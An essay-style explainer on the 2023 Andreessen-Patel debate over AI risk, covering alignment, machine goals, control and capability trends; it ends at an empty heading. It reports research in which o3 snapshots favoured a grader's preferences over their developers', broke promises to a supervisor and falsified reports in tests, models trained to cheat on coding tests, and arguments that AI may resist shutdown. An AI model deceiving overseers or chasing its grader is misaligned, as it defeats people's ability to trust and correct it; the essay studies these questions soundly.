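# Dwarkesh Patel's "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI" and the essay it answers

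## The two essays and what their authors agree on

On 6 June 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words. He argues that artificial intelligence will make almost everything people care about better, and that anyone who fears AI will kill humanity has misunderstood what AI is. Within nine days the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied with "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", which goes through the argument point by point. Patel shares much of Andreessen's optimism, but objects that he dismisses, without answering it, the worry that people may fail to control AI systems once they match and then surpass human abilities.

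At the University of Illinois, Andreessen made his name by co-creating Mosaic, an early web browser that became the foundation of Netscape. He later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which backs AI companies. Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews, admired Andreessen and had interviewed him four months before the rebuttal appeared. He presented that episode, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Marc Andreessen* (2023), as a conversation with "the brilliant Marc Andreessen".

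Public debate about AI was already intense. ChatGPT had been out for six months. In March an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published a few weeks later, Andreessen told the technology analyst Ben Thompson why he had written the essay. He said the technology industry has a duty to tell the public what it is building. He was also exasperated that "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", and in Brussels and other capitals. People may hold whatever opinions they like, he said, but he did not want governments to write laws in that mood. He compared the feeling to one he had in April 2020, when New York City asked people to drop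 off rain ponchos for hospital staff and he wrote an earlier manifesto, "It's Time to Build".

### Andreessen's case

Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other, one that takes input, processes it and produces output, and that people own and control. His optimism follows from what he believes about intelligence. Smarter people do better in nearly every part of life, from health and income to parenting and resolving conflicts, and he calls this the best-validated conclusion in social science. People also used their intelligence to build science, medicine and industry, and raised humanity's standard of living by a factor he puts at 10,000 over 4,000 years. He reasons that AI, by adding machine intelligence to human intelligence, should improve whatever intelligence improves.

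The last step is the shaky one, because studies of intelligence measure people's own mental abilities, not how much a person of middling ability gains from consulting a brilliant machine. That gain may be large, but showing it would take separate evidence. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objects for a different reason. He says that Andreessen lists only the successes of human intelligence, though people have also used it to build instruments of destruction.

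Andreessen predicts that every child will have a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable", and that every adult will have a similar coach and adviser. Scientists and political leaders will have AI assistants. He expects productivity to grow much faster, new medicines to arrive and the arts to enter a golden age. He also expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders make terrible decisions under pressure with little information, and AI advisers would help them make better ones. Jacobs replies that governments at war often want to kill a lot of people, and good advice would help them do it. Andreessen concludes that, with so much at stake, developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation".

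Andreessen explains the widespread fear of AI by arguing that every important technology, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, a wave of contagious and irrational fear. He points to the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old examples. He admits that a panic can form around a legitimate concern and that some technologies have led to bad outcomes. This weakens his argument more than he seems to notice, because if panics sometimes attach to real dangers, you can't tell from a panic alone whether this danger is real. Jacobs asks where the archive records the people who predicted harm and turned out to be right. The question is fair, since a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false.

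Andreessen also sorts the people who want regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. He then promises to judge the arguments on their merits and addresses five fears.

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error, arguing that a machine is not alive and therefore has no goals.

Andreessen interprets the fear that AI will ruin society as a fear of hate speech and misinformation, and answers it from his experience of social media. He grants that every platform needs some restrictions, since every country bans some content. But he argues that once a framework for restricting content exists, government agencies and activist groups will demand more and more restrictions. He thinks the stakes are far higher with AI because he expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world".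 A *WIRED* article that the futurist Gerd Leonhard (2023) excerpts in *Marc Andreessen’s “Why AI Will Save the World”* points out that Andreessen never denies AI will spread hate speech and misinformation. He only says that policing them would be worse.

Andreessen's answer on jobs is standard economics, and he gives it with some care. When machines raise productivity, prices fall and customers have money left over. They spend it on other things, and new industries hire people to supply them. Wages rise as well, because each worker produces more and employers compete to hire him. People who expect mass unemployment assume instead that there is a fixed amount of work, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. Andreessen then supposes that machines replace all existing human labour. He says prices would drop to nearly zero, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would "employ as many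 people and AI as they could" to meet it. The argument may fail here, because it depends on people being worth hiring for the new jobs. If a machine can do those jobs too, for almost nothing, it is not clear why anyone would pay a person a good wage to do them.

On inequality, Andreessen disputes Marx. He argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody, so AI companies will cut prices until everybody can afford the product, and users will capture most of the value. His example is Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car to pay for cheaper cars, and so made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. The example shows a product reaching many more buyers, but it also shows one owner ending up with an enormous fortune. Leonhard is doubtful about wages because, he says, American workers have not usually shared in past productivity gains.

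The fifth fear, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, is the only one Andreessen accepts. He thinks banning AI is hopeless because it is built from mathematics and code, which anyone can learn from free courses and only a totalitarian state could suppress. He would rather enforce the laws that already forbid hacking, theft and bioweapons, and use AI for defence. For instance, he suggests countering fake videos with cryptographic signatures that let people prove their own recordings are real.

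The last risk Andreessen discusses is the one he calls the greatest, that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not. He writes that China's government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that model. He adopts Ronald Reagan's strategy of "We win, they lose" from the Cold War.

The policy proposals follow from all this:

- Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments should not shield them from competition.
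- Startups should have the same freedom, with no government help.
- Open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, should face no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments should work with private companies to use AI defensively, against misuse and also against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
- The West should use its full private, scientific and governmental power to dominate AI worldwide, "including ultimately inside China itself".

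The third and fifth items sit awkwardly together, since whatever anyone may download, a Chinese laboratory may download too. Andreessen does not discuss this.

Andreessen's outlook has changed little since. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive. A month later, talking to Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS in *Beyond P(doom)*, he called regulation one of the main obstacles to progress.

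### What Patel grants

Patel begins his reply with a list of substantial agreements. He thinks people overstate the risks from misinformation and inequality, so he and Andreessen agree on two of the five fears. He also thinks that naive regulation of AI would probably do more harm than good, that it would be bad for China to outpace America in AI, and that technology has greatly improved human life.

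Much of Andreessen's essay appeals to history, pointing out that people feared the mechanical loom, the car and the radio, and that life got better anyway. Patel can accept all of this. His argument doesn't assume that new technologies turn out badly, so past false alarms don't refute it.

Andreessen and Patel agree only in part about regulation. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever" and expects new rules to end in a cartel of big companies. Patel objects to naive rules, which is compatible with supporting careful ones, such as rules aimed at a specific, testable danger.

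Patel also looks forward to abundance, on the condition that "we solve alignment". Andreessen writes that AI will accelerate very quickly "if we let it". So for Andreessen, the main obstacle to the benefits is people who would forbid or slow the work. Patel sees a technical problem as well, which would remain even if there were no regulators.

### Alignment, misuse and moderation

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Misalignment means the system pursues something else.

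Suppose a shop owner puts a chatbot in charge of refunds. She wants satisfied customers, but satisfaction is hard to measure, so she has the bot trained to close as many complaints as possible within a day. The bot learns that the quickest way to close a complaint is to tell the customer that the money is on its way, whether or not it is. It closes many complaints, but the customers are furious. Nobody hacked the bot, and neither the owner nor the customers wanted this. It happened because the training rewarded closing complaints, which was only a stand-in for satisfying customers.

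That is misalignment on a small scale, and the owner will soon notice and switch the bot off. Patel worries about systems at least as capable as people, where it may be much harder to notice the problem and switch the system off.

Misuse is a different problem, because the system does what its user intends and the intention is harmful. For example, a swindler might ask a chatbot for a thousand convincing emails that promise fake refunds, and the chatbot writes them. The *WIRED* passages that Leonhard quotes include a much worse case, in which an infinitely helpful AI coach helps its human master commit genocide. Better alignment with the user would make such a coach more dangerous.

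Content moderation means deciding what a system may say. The shop owner moderates her bot if she forbids it to swear or discuss politics, and people can argue about whether her rules are prudish or partisan. But those rules don't determine whether the bot lies about refunds or pays them on time.

Patel says that Andreessen conflates restrictions on what AI may say with alignment, and Andreessen's essay supports this. In his section on AI ruining society, Andreessen writes that "AI safety" was the term of people who fear AI will kill everyone, and that "AI alignment" is now the term of people who worry about harmful speech. He asks whose values AI is supposed to be aligned with, and treats the dispute as a repeat of the fights over social media censorship. His history is wrong, because researchers who feared losing control of AI were using "alignment" for their own problem years before chatbots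 reached the public. His confusion is partly excusable, since by 2023 people were using the word for both problems. The two are also connected, because a company that forbids certain outputs needs a model that obeys the ban.

Andreessen's question about whose values AI should follow is also a good one, but it comes second. Before people can argue over whose instructions a powerful system should follow, someone has to be able to make it follow instructions reliably. This is true whether they want no speech rules or strict moderation. So a reader could accept everything Andreessen says about the thought police without learning whether the refund bot will lie.

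Much of Andreessen's own programme relies on alignment. He wants AI to guard computer networks and hunt terrorists, which works only if the defending systems do what the defenders want. The tireless tutor is good for a child only if it is actually trying to teach her. When he writes "We win, they lose", he assumes that whoever builds the strongest AI will control it. His remedy of enforcing existing law works well for misuse, where there is a person to arrest, but in the case of the refund bot the police would have nobody to charge with intending the lie.

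Setting aside misinformation, inequality, China and the record of past technology, Patel and Andreessen disagree mostly about whether people can keep control of AI models at and beyond human level. Andreessen includes human control in his description of AI, which he says is "controlled by people, like any other technology". Patel thinks it is obviously false that a person will completely control any system he builds, and that a programmer like Andreessen ought to know this.

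## Whether a machine that is not alive can have goals

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone "a profound category error". His reason is roughly that an AI system can't want anything, so there is not much for people to lose control of. A category error is the mistake of giving a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as hunger to the number seven. If he is right, the fear doesn't make sense, so nobody needs to run tests or estimate probabilities.

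Andreessen needs three premises to get there:

1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers, and it is not alive.
2. Only living things, which evolution has shaped to fight for survival, have wants or goals.
3. Whatever has no wants cannot decide to kill anyone.

Andreessen adds that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". His conclusion follows from his premises as long as "want" and "goal" mean the same thing throughout.

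Nobody in this dispute thinks that AI is alive, and Andreessen has continued to describe it as a tool. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss why AI is best understood as code. In a May 2026 conversation with Rogan, Andreessen described AI as a universal layer of cognitive augmentation.

Calling a model "code" is slightly misleading, though. Engineers write the training program, but the finished model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted. No engineer can read those numbers and say what the model will do, whereas a toaster's designer can point to the spring and the timer. Saying what a thing is made of also rarely settles what it can do, since a person can be truthfully described as chemistry and still have goals.

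### What a chess program wants

A chess program is a good test of the claim that only living things have goals. The program lists its legal moves, the possible replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on for many moves ahead. It scores the positions at the end of this search, then plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program.

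If you block a chess program's attack with a rook, it finds another way to attack. It gives up its queen if doing so forces checkmate three moves later. Someone who has never seen the code but assumes the program is trying to win can't predict its moves, but he can predict quite confidently that he will lose. Assuming that a toaster wants golden toast is useless for predicting what it will do, because it follows its timer even when that burns a thin slice.

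So the program has a goal in the functional sense, meaning that its behaviour reliably steers towards a particular outcome. It isn't alive, and nobody thinks it enjoys winning, but having a goal in this sense doesn't require conscious wanting, where it feels like something to want. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, have goals in the same sense. An agent that tries a second command when the first one fails is steering towards finishing the task, whether or not it feels anything.

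Philosophers have tried to define the functional sense exactly, which is harder than it looks. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition by which a system is goal-directed to the extent that you can predict its behaviour by assuming it chooses the best way to reach some outcome. Their main example is a mouse in a maze, which has the goal of getting the cheese if it keeps heading there, but not if it wanders at random. They compare it with a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its server.

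But in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse that is searching looks the same as one that is wandering. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If two mice each have to guess what the other will do, the calculation soon becomes too big for any computer. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that the measure only reflects how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

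This is a good reason to be careful about claiming to know a language model's goals. It doesn't support Andreessen's argument, because the mouse is alive and its goals are just as hard to identify.

Some philosophers would say that machines can have more than functional goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories of what those are. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, and keeps its plans in ordinary English. If a desire is a disposition to act and reason in certain ways, such an agent can have desires. A theory that ties desire to the inner workings of human minds may rule this out. Someone could therefore defend Andreessen's premise by defending one of the stricter theories, but not just by observing that the machine is not alive.

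Andreessen is right that evolution gave animals hunger, fear and rivalry, and that there is no reason to expect a computer program to have them by default. Anyone who imagines an AI resenting its makers is probably picturing an animal. But evolution worked by keeping whatever behaviour succeeded and discarding the rest, and training an AI system works in a broadly similar way. Andreessen gives no reason why training can't produce goals when natural selection can.

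The remaining claim is that a thing without wants cannot decide to kill. That may be true if deciding requires conscious desire, but people can die without anyone having decided to kill them. Patel mentions that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. He uses the example to discuss control, but it also applies here, because the reactor melted down without wanting anything. A chess program has no feelings either, but it takes a bishop when that helps it win the game.

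Andreessen's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "want", which can mean to desire consciously or to steer reliably towards an outcome. He may well be right that AI has no conscious desires, but the danger doesn't depend on them. It may depend on reliable steering towards an outcome, which machines plainly do.

One of Andreessen's defenders commented under Patel's essay that Patel had missed the point about the category error. The commenter wrote that AI is a buzzword for programs that run statistical models, and that there is no basis for supposing they are on a path to far outpace people or escape their control. This may be a better argument than Andreessen's, but it is a different one, because it is a forecast about what programs will be able to do, and new programs can prove it wrong. If it is a category error to say that a machine has goals, as Andreessen claims, it will remain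 one however capable programs become.

Andreessen doesn't describe AI consistently. Early in the essay, he promises children an infinitely compassionate tutor that will help them with "the machine version of infinite love", and he says medical chatbots are already more empathetic than their human counterparts. A few pages later, he says AI wants nothing because it is only math and code. Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, calls this a bait and switch. He predicts that Andreessen will never explain how a machine can have every human virtue and no human vice. He also recalls a chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his spouse, and imagines Andreessen replying that it was only processing language in response to prompts.

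Jacobs goes too far when he calls the essay a con. Andreessen could reasonably say that the tutor is compassionate in the sense that it behaves as a compassionate person would, whatever goes on inside it. But by the same standard, a chatbot that tries to break up a marriage is malicious, and Andreessen can't accept that standard for kind behaviour and then object that the chatbot isn't alive.

### Why the training objective need not become the goal

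Another of Patel's readers offered a quicker refutation. Developers build language models around the goal of minimising a loss function, the reader wrote, and that goal "creates emergent goals". To predict the next word well, for instance, a model has to learn grammar, logic and problem solving. The reader added that, with the wrong loss function, an emergent goal could be to kill you.

A loss function turns a model's errors into a number. Given the words "The cat sat on the", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the real text continues with "mat", and the model gave "mat" the probability p, the loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over a huge amount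 of text.

The training program therefore changes the model to reduce the loss, but it doesn't follow that the model is trying to reduce anything. When somebody asks the finished model for a recipe, there is usually no correct next word to compare its answer with, and it calculates no loss. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) mentions "reduce training loss" as an obvious candidate for a language model's drive, but treats it as too abstract to be a likely psychological goal. One can usually guess whether an animal is feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, but researchers still dispute whether language models have any drives.

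Evolution, which Andreessen himself brings up, shows that a process can produce goals very different from what it selects for. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but people want food, sex and company, and many use contraception.

The same thing happens in machines. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right. While the coin stays there, nobody can tell from the score whether the system is pursuing the coin or just running right. If you move the coin, the system can run straight past it. The paper also mentions a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

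The refund bot learned to do what the shop owner rewarded, but she rewarded the wrong thing, closed complaints. In the coin example, the reward was right and the system still learned something else. So a developer may choose a perfect training objective, see perfect results, and still not know what the model will steer towards in a situation that training didn't cover. Alignment researchers worry about this as a separate problem from choosing the wrong reward.

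The gap may also become harder to see as models improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with a different goal may find it useful to behave well. It also cautions that evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems is still limited and often anecdotal.

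So the reader was right that training can give a model goals, but wrong to think that the loss function is automatically one of them. Researchers have to find out by experiment what goals a model has learned.

### What o3 learned about its grader

Finding out whether a language model is doing what its developers intended or only what its grader rewards is much harder than moving a coin. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as it rewards what the developers intended, both tendencies produce the same answers.

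Højmark and his colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how. They took two copies of the same model and trained each of them further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code, and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so that the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and looked at the quotation marks. They measured this gap:

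gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and the leadership doesn't) − (rate of single quotes when the leadership prefers them and the grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. The researchers gave the grader and users opposing tastes because a model that learns only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and use single quotes for their sake.

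They applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before OpenAI had given it any safety training. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks and three questions of style. The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against an invented EU law.

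Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership demands honesty, and 9% of the time after training on the opposite documents. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model gets into trouble unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

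The late snapshot of o3 broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so it would be wrong to conclude that they taught o3 to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep its promise most of the time.

In one transcript, which the researchers admit they cherry-picked, the late snapshot recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and infers that the grader will run automatic tests on the code. It then plans to make the promise and break it, which it describes in its written reasoning as "explicit deception". In another transcript, the model answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones.

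To check that their method measures what it is meant to, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. As expected, these models followed the grader more closely than they did without that training. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for another.

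These results are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's view. Nobody at OpenAI programmed o3 to put its grader above the company's leadership. That tendency came from training, grew as training went on, and showed up in tasks as different as punctuation and keeping promises. Although o3 is not alive, the tendency is a goal in the functional sense, or at least the beginnings of one.

The results also bear on the argument about loss functions. If a model automatically had the goal of pursuing its training score, the early snapshot should have been about as sensitive to its grader as the late one, but it was much less sensitive. Pursuing the grader's approval seems to be something a model can learn to different degrees.

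The evidence has limits. It comes from a single training run, without the safety training that a released product gets, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also requires training the model further, which may have had unnoticed side effects. The researchers can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

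A machine can have goals, but that doesn't mean they will be harmful. A chess program's goal is harmless, and so is that of a tutor, human or software, who reliably steers children towards understanding fractions. Breaking a promise to a supervisor is also far less serious than killing someone. To argue that a machine's goals could lead to catastrophe, Andreessen's critics have to show that a very capable system could acquire a goal that conflicts with human interests, and that people might fail to stop it.

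Andreessen's essay contains a reason to expect the opposite, though he doesn't present it as one. He claims that intelligence improves nearly everything, including the understanding of other people's perspectives, and he counts ethics and morality among the products of intelligence. So one might hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good.

In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He called this claim the orthogonality thesis, a name that comes from geometry. If intelligence and goals are the perpendicular axes of a graph, nearly every point on it is a possible mind, including a brilliant one whose only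 aim is to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom says "almost" because a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal.

Andreessen's evidence doesn't count against this, because it comes from people. People at every level of intelligence start life with a capacity for affection, grow up among others and need their goodwill. Given that, it is not surprising if smarter people are better at settling quarrels. But Andreessen insists that AI lacks the evolutionary history that made people this way, so he can't assume that intelligence will affect a machine the way it affects a person. Even in people, intelligence is only loosely connected to good behavior, since understanding other people's perspectives also helps a swindler.

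The orthogonality thesis, however, is only about what is possible. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they try to get rid of systems that behave badly. The thesis alone therefore doesn't show that AI is dangerous, but Bostrom argues in the same paper that a wide range of final goals would give an intelligent agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Even the machine that calculates pi could calculate more digits with more computers. Whether developers' good intentions are enough therefore depends on how reliably training produces the goal they intend, and the o3 results are not reassuring about that.

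Andreessen has since responded to the orthogonality thesis in *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, an episode of Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan's podcast in which the hosts put some of his critics' objections to him. In the episode, which has a seven-minute segment on orthogonality and AI as a runaway process, he says that being highly capable is different from being able to form sophisticated intentions. Bostrom could agree. If the two are separate, a machine might become extremely capable without ever forming intentions of its own, as Andreessen expects, but its capability would also be no guarantee that any intentions it did form would be good.

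Andreessen makes a more promising remark in the same episode, that "you can morally reason with an LLM today" (a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT), and that these models are very good at it. That ability is useful, because a developer who wants a model to act morally is better off starting with one that can tell a lie from an honest mistake. But a model can reason about morality without acting on it. In the transcript of the broken promise, o3 correctly identified what it was about to do as deception and still went ahead.

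## Whether people control what they build, and how to test it

Andreessen writes that AI is "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". But people can build, own and use something without controlling it. A man who builds a bonfire in his own garden is responsible if it burns down his neighbour's fence, but building the fire didn't give him control of it.

Patel denies that anyone can "completely control" what they build, but Andreessen never said "completely". Andreessen compared AI with other technologies, and people control cars well enough, though not completely. Cars crash, but each crash does limited damage, and engineers learn from it. If AI is like that, Patel's objection is true but doesn't undermine Andreessen's argument, so Patel's case depends largely on whether his examples show that AI is different.

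### Accidents that nobody wanted

Patel's readers quote two of his examples. He mentions the Chernobyl meltdown and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose biologists did not want to start a pandemic.

Wuhan is a poor example, because scientists still dispute whether Covid came from a laboratory. If the virus passed to people from animals at a market, the institute's biologists didn't lose control of anything. One of Patel's readers rejected the example for a similar reason. But the argument requires only one undisputed accident, such as Chernobyl.

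In April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were running a safety test at very low power, with several protective systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods began to slide into the core to stop the reaction. The rods' graphite tips sped the reaction up for a few seconds, and the reactor exploded. People owned and operated the reactor, but their attempt to shut it down helped destroy it.

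The reader who rejected the Wuhan example called Chernobyl an egregious case of operator error. That is partly true, but it doesn't help Andreessen, because the mistakes people make in running a machine are part of how well they control it.

The physicist Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes an accident that is harder to blame on careless operators. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers were excellent physicists, but they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would take almost no part in the reaction, and it supplied extra fuel. Their failure to predict what their own design would do is closer to the situation with AI, since the engineers who train a language model can't work out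 from its internal numbers how it will behave.

None of these accidents required hostile intent. Even if Andreessen is right that AI won't "develop a mind of its own" and decide to kill us, people still build things they don't fully understand, and some of those things do great damage when they behave unexpectedly. The more a thing can do, the more damage its unexpected behavior can cause.

The argument has a gap because humanity survived Chernobyl and Castle Bravo. A reactor stays where it is, and workers can eventually bury it in concrete. An accident that causes extinction requires a system whose failures people can't contain afterwards.

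Jacobs argues from the example of AI itself. Nobody designed chatbots to invent court decisions and then insist that the decisions are real, but chatbots have done it. He writes that the results have not been tragic so far, but doubts that this will last as AI spreads into more of society.

Another of Patel's readers found the idea of control confusing and preferred to ask whether AI could have terrible consequences that nobody intended. The reader compared AI to the atomic bomb. A president controls his own bombs but can't stop others from using theirs against him. If submarines became easy to find, a country might feel forced to strike first, even though its forces obeyed every order. Andreessen's phrase "controlled by people" obscures this problem, because each person may control his own machine while nobody controls the result. The reader doubted that alignment would help much with such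 dangers. That seems right, and it is a reason to worry even about AI that obeys its owners perfectly.

### More powerful than any human

Patel writes that AI is "potentially more powerful than any human". Some readers asked what justified this claim. One pointed out that Andreessen only talks about augmenting human intelligence and never predicts superhuman intelligence. Another replied that superhuman intelligence follows from everything Andreessen expects AI to do.

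The second reader has the stronger argument. Andreessen expects people with AI to cure all diseases and travel between the stars. If people can do these things only with AI, then the AI contributes something that no person could. He also expects AI to become the control layer for everything. That would make it powerful even if it were not especially clever, because a mediocre program that runs the electricity grid has more power than a genius who has no access to anything.

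In 2023 people could reasonably doubt that such systems were coming soon. Researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as its developers add size, data and computing power. One reader argued that expecting general intelligence from scaling up language models was like making cars faster and expecting a supersonic jet. The reader wrote that people create new knowledge as they think, whereas language models improve only when somebody gives them more training data, so the models would never acquire creativity, agency or disobedience.

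Another reader, who gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, thought that training a large enough agent for long enough on varied and ambitious tasks would probably produce it. This reader asked what skill such an agent would lack that would stop it from automating AI research. The sceptic answered that it could take over some of a researcher's tasks but could not do research on its own. The exchange was useful because people could check whether an agent can do research on its own.

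METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a way to measure progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. They fit this curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. The goal is to find h, the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

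In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gave the same rate and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

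METR also assessed AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. It is hard to maintain that a program lacks agency when it has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person more than three working days. The sceptic could still say that AI has not replaced the researchers, since people supervise the work.

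Developers enlarged their models but also added a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the sceptic may have been right that size alone wouldn't be enough. This hardly affects Patel's premise, which doesn't depend on how the systems become capable.

It is easy to read too much into the time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, although the graph measures software tasks. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, and finishing a coding task is not the same as having power over anyone.

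In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen argues that the world, with its 8 billion people, is too messy to change as quickly as utopians and doomers expect. He is probably right that hospitals and law firms will take years to adapt. But a laboratory can lose control of a model before anyone outside has used that model.

### Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis

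Andreessen asks the people who fear AI what their "testable hypothesis" is, what would falsify it, and how we would know we were getting into a danger zone. He says the only answer he usually gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!", and concludes that their position is not scientific.

So he rejects what he calls a precautionary stance, the view that a possible catastrophe justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the danger. He says it may require "large amounts of physical violence and death", because some people have called for airstrikes on data centres. Jacobs replies that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist Andreessen has in mind, is about as extreme as critics of AI get. The objection to airstrikes also doesn't apply to making companies test their models.

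Andreessen's questions are good, and people who worry about AI should want to answer them. But nobody can test whether something would kill everyone by trying it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had to work out whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it couldn't. They had a good theory of nuclear reactions to work from, yet even with that theory, the designers of Castle Bravo made a major mistake nine years later. Nobody has a theory as good for predicting what training will do to a language model.

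Researchers can test the steps that lead to the catastrophe. They can test whether models pick up goals that their developers didn't intend, as the o3 experiments suggest, and whether models act on those goals when instructed not to. They can also test whether developers can train the bad behaviour away, and whether developers can tell when they have failed. Any of these tests could support Andreessen's view.

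People who fear AI also sometimes change their minds. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British research programme on safeguarded AI, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* why he has lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to 5%. That is still alarming, but the change suggests that his belief responds to evidence and argument.

One of Patel's readers made a legal version of Andreessen's complaint. The reader wrote that the law should rest on "firm objective evidence", and that regulating AI because of imagined dangers is like regulating lasers in case somebody builds one that eats through the Earth's core. By contrast, the reader argued, anybody can show that nuclear bombs explode and that viruses spread. The reader added that a chatbot that explains how to make dynamite only does what Google already does, and that the US Constitution protects publishing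 such information.

This argument is serious when applied to chatbots that only talk, but much weaker when applied to agents, which can also use a computer to do things. The laser is also an unfair comparison, because no company is making progress every few months toward a laser that reaches the Earth's core.

Another reader asked how much damage an AI would have to do before regulation was justified. The sceptic dismissed the question as irrelevant, but if regulation requires proof of harm, somebody has to say how much harm is enough. That proof could come too late if the harm is one people might not recover from. It would be more sensible to require evidence that the mechanism is real, which experiments can supply.

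### What the tests have found

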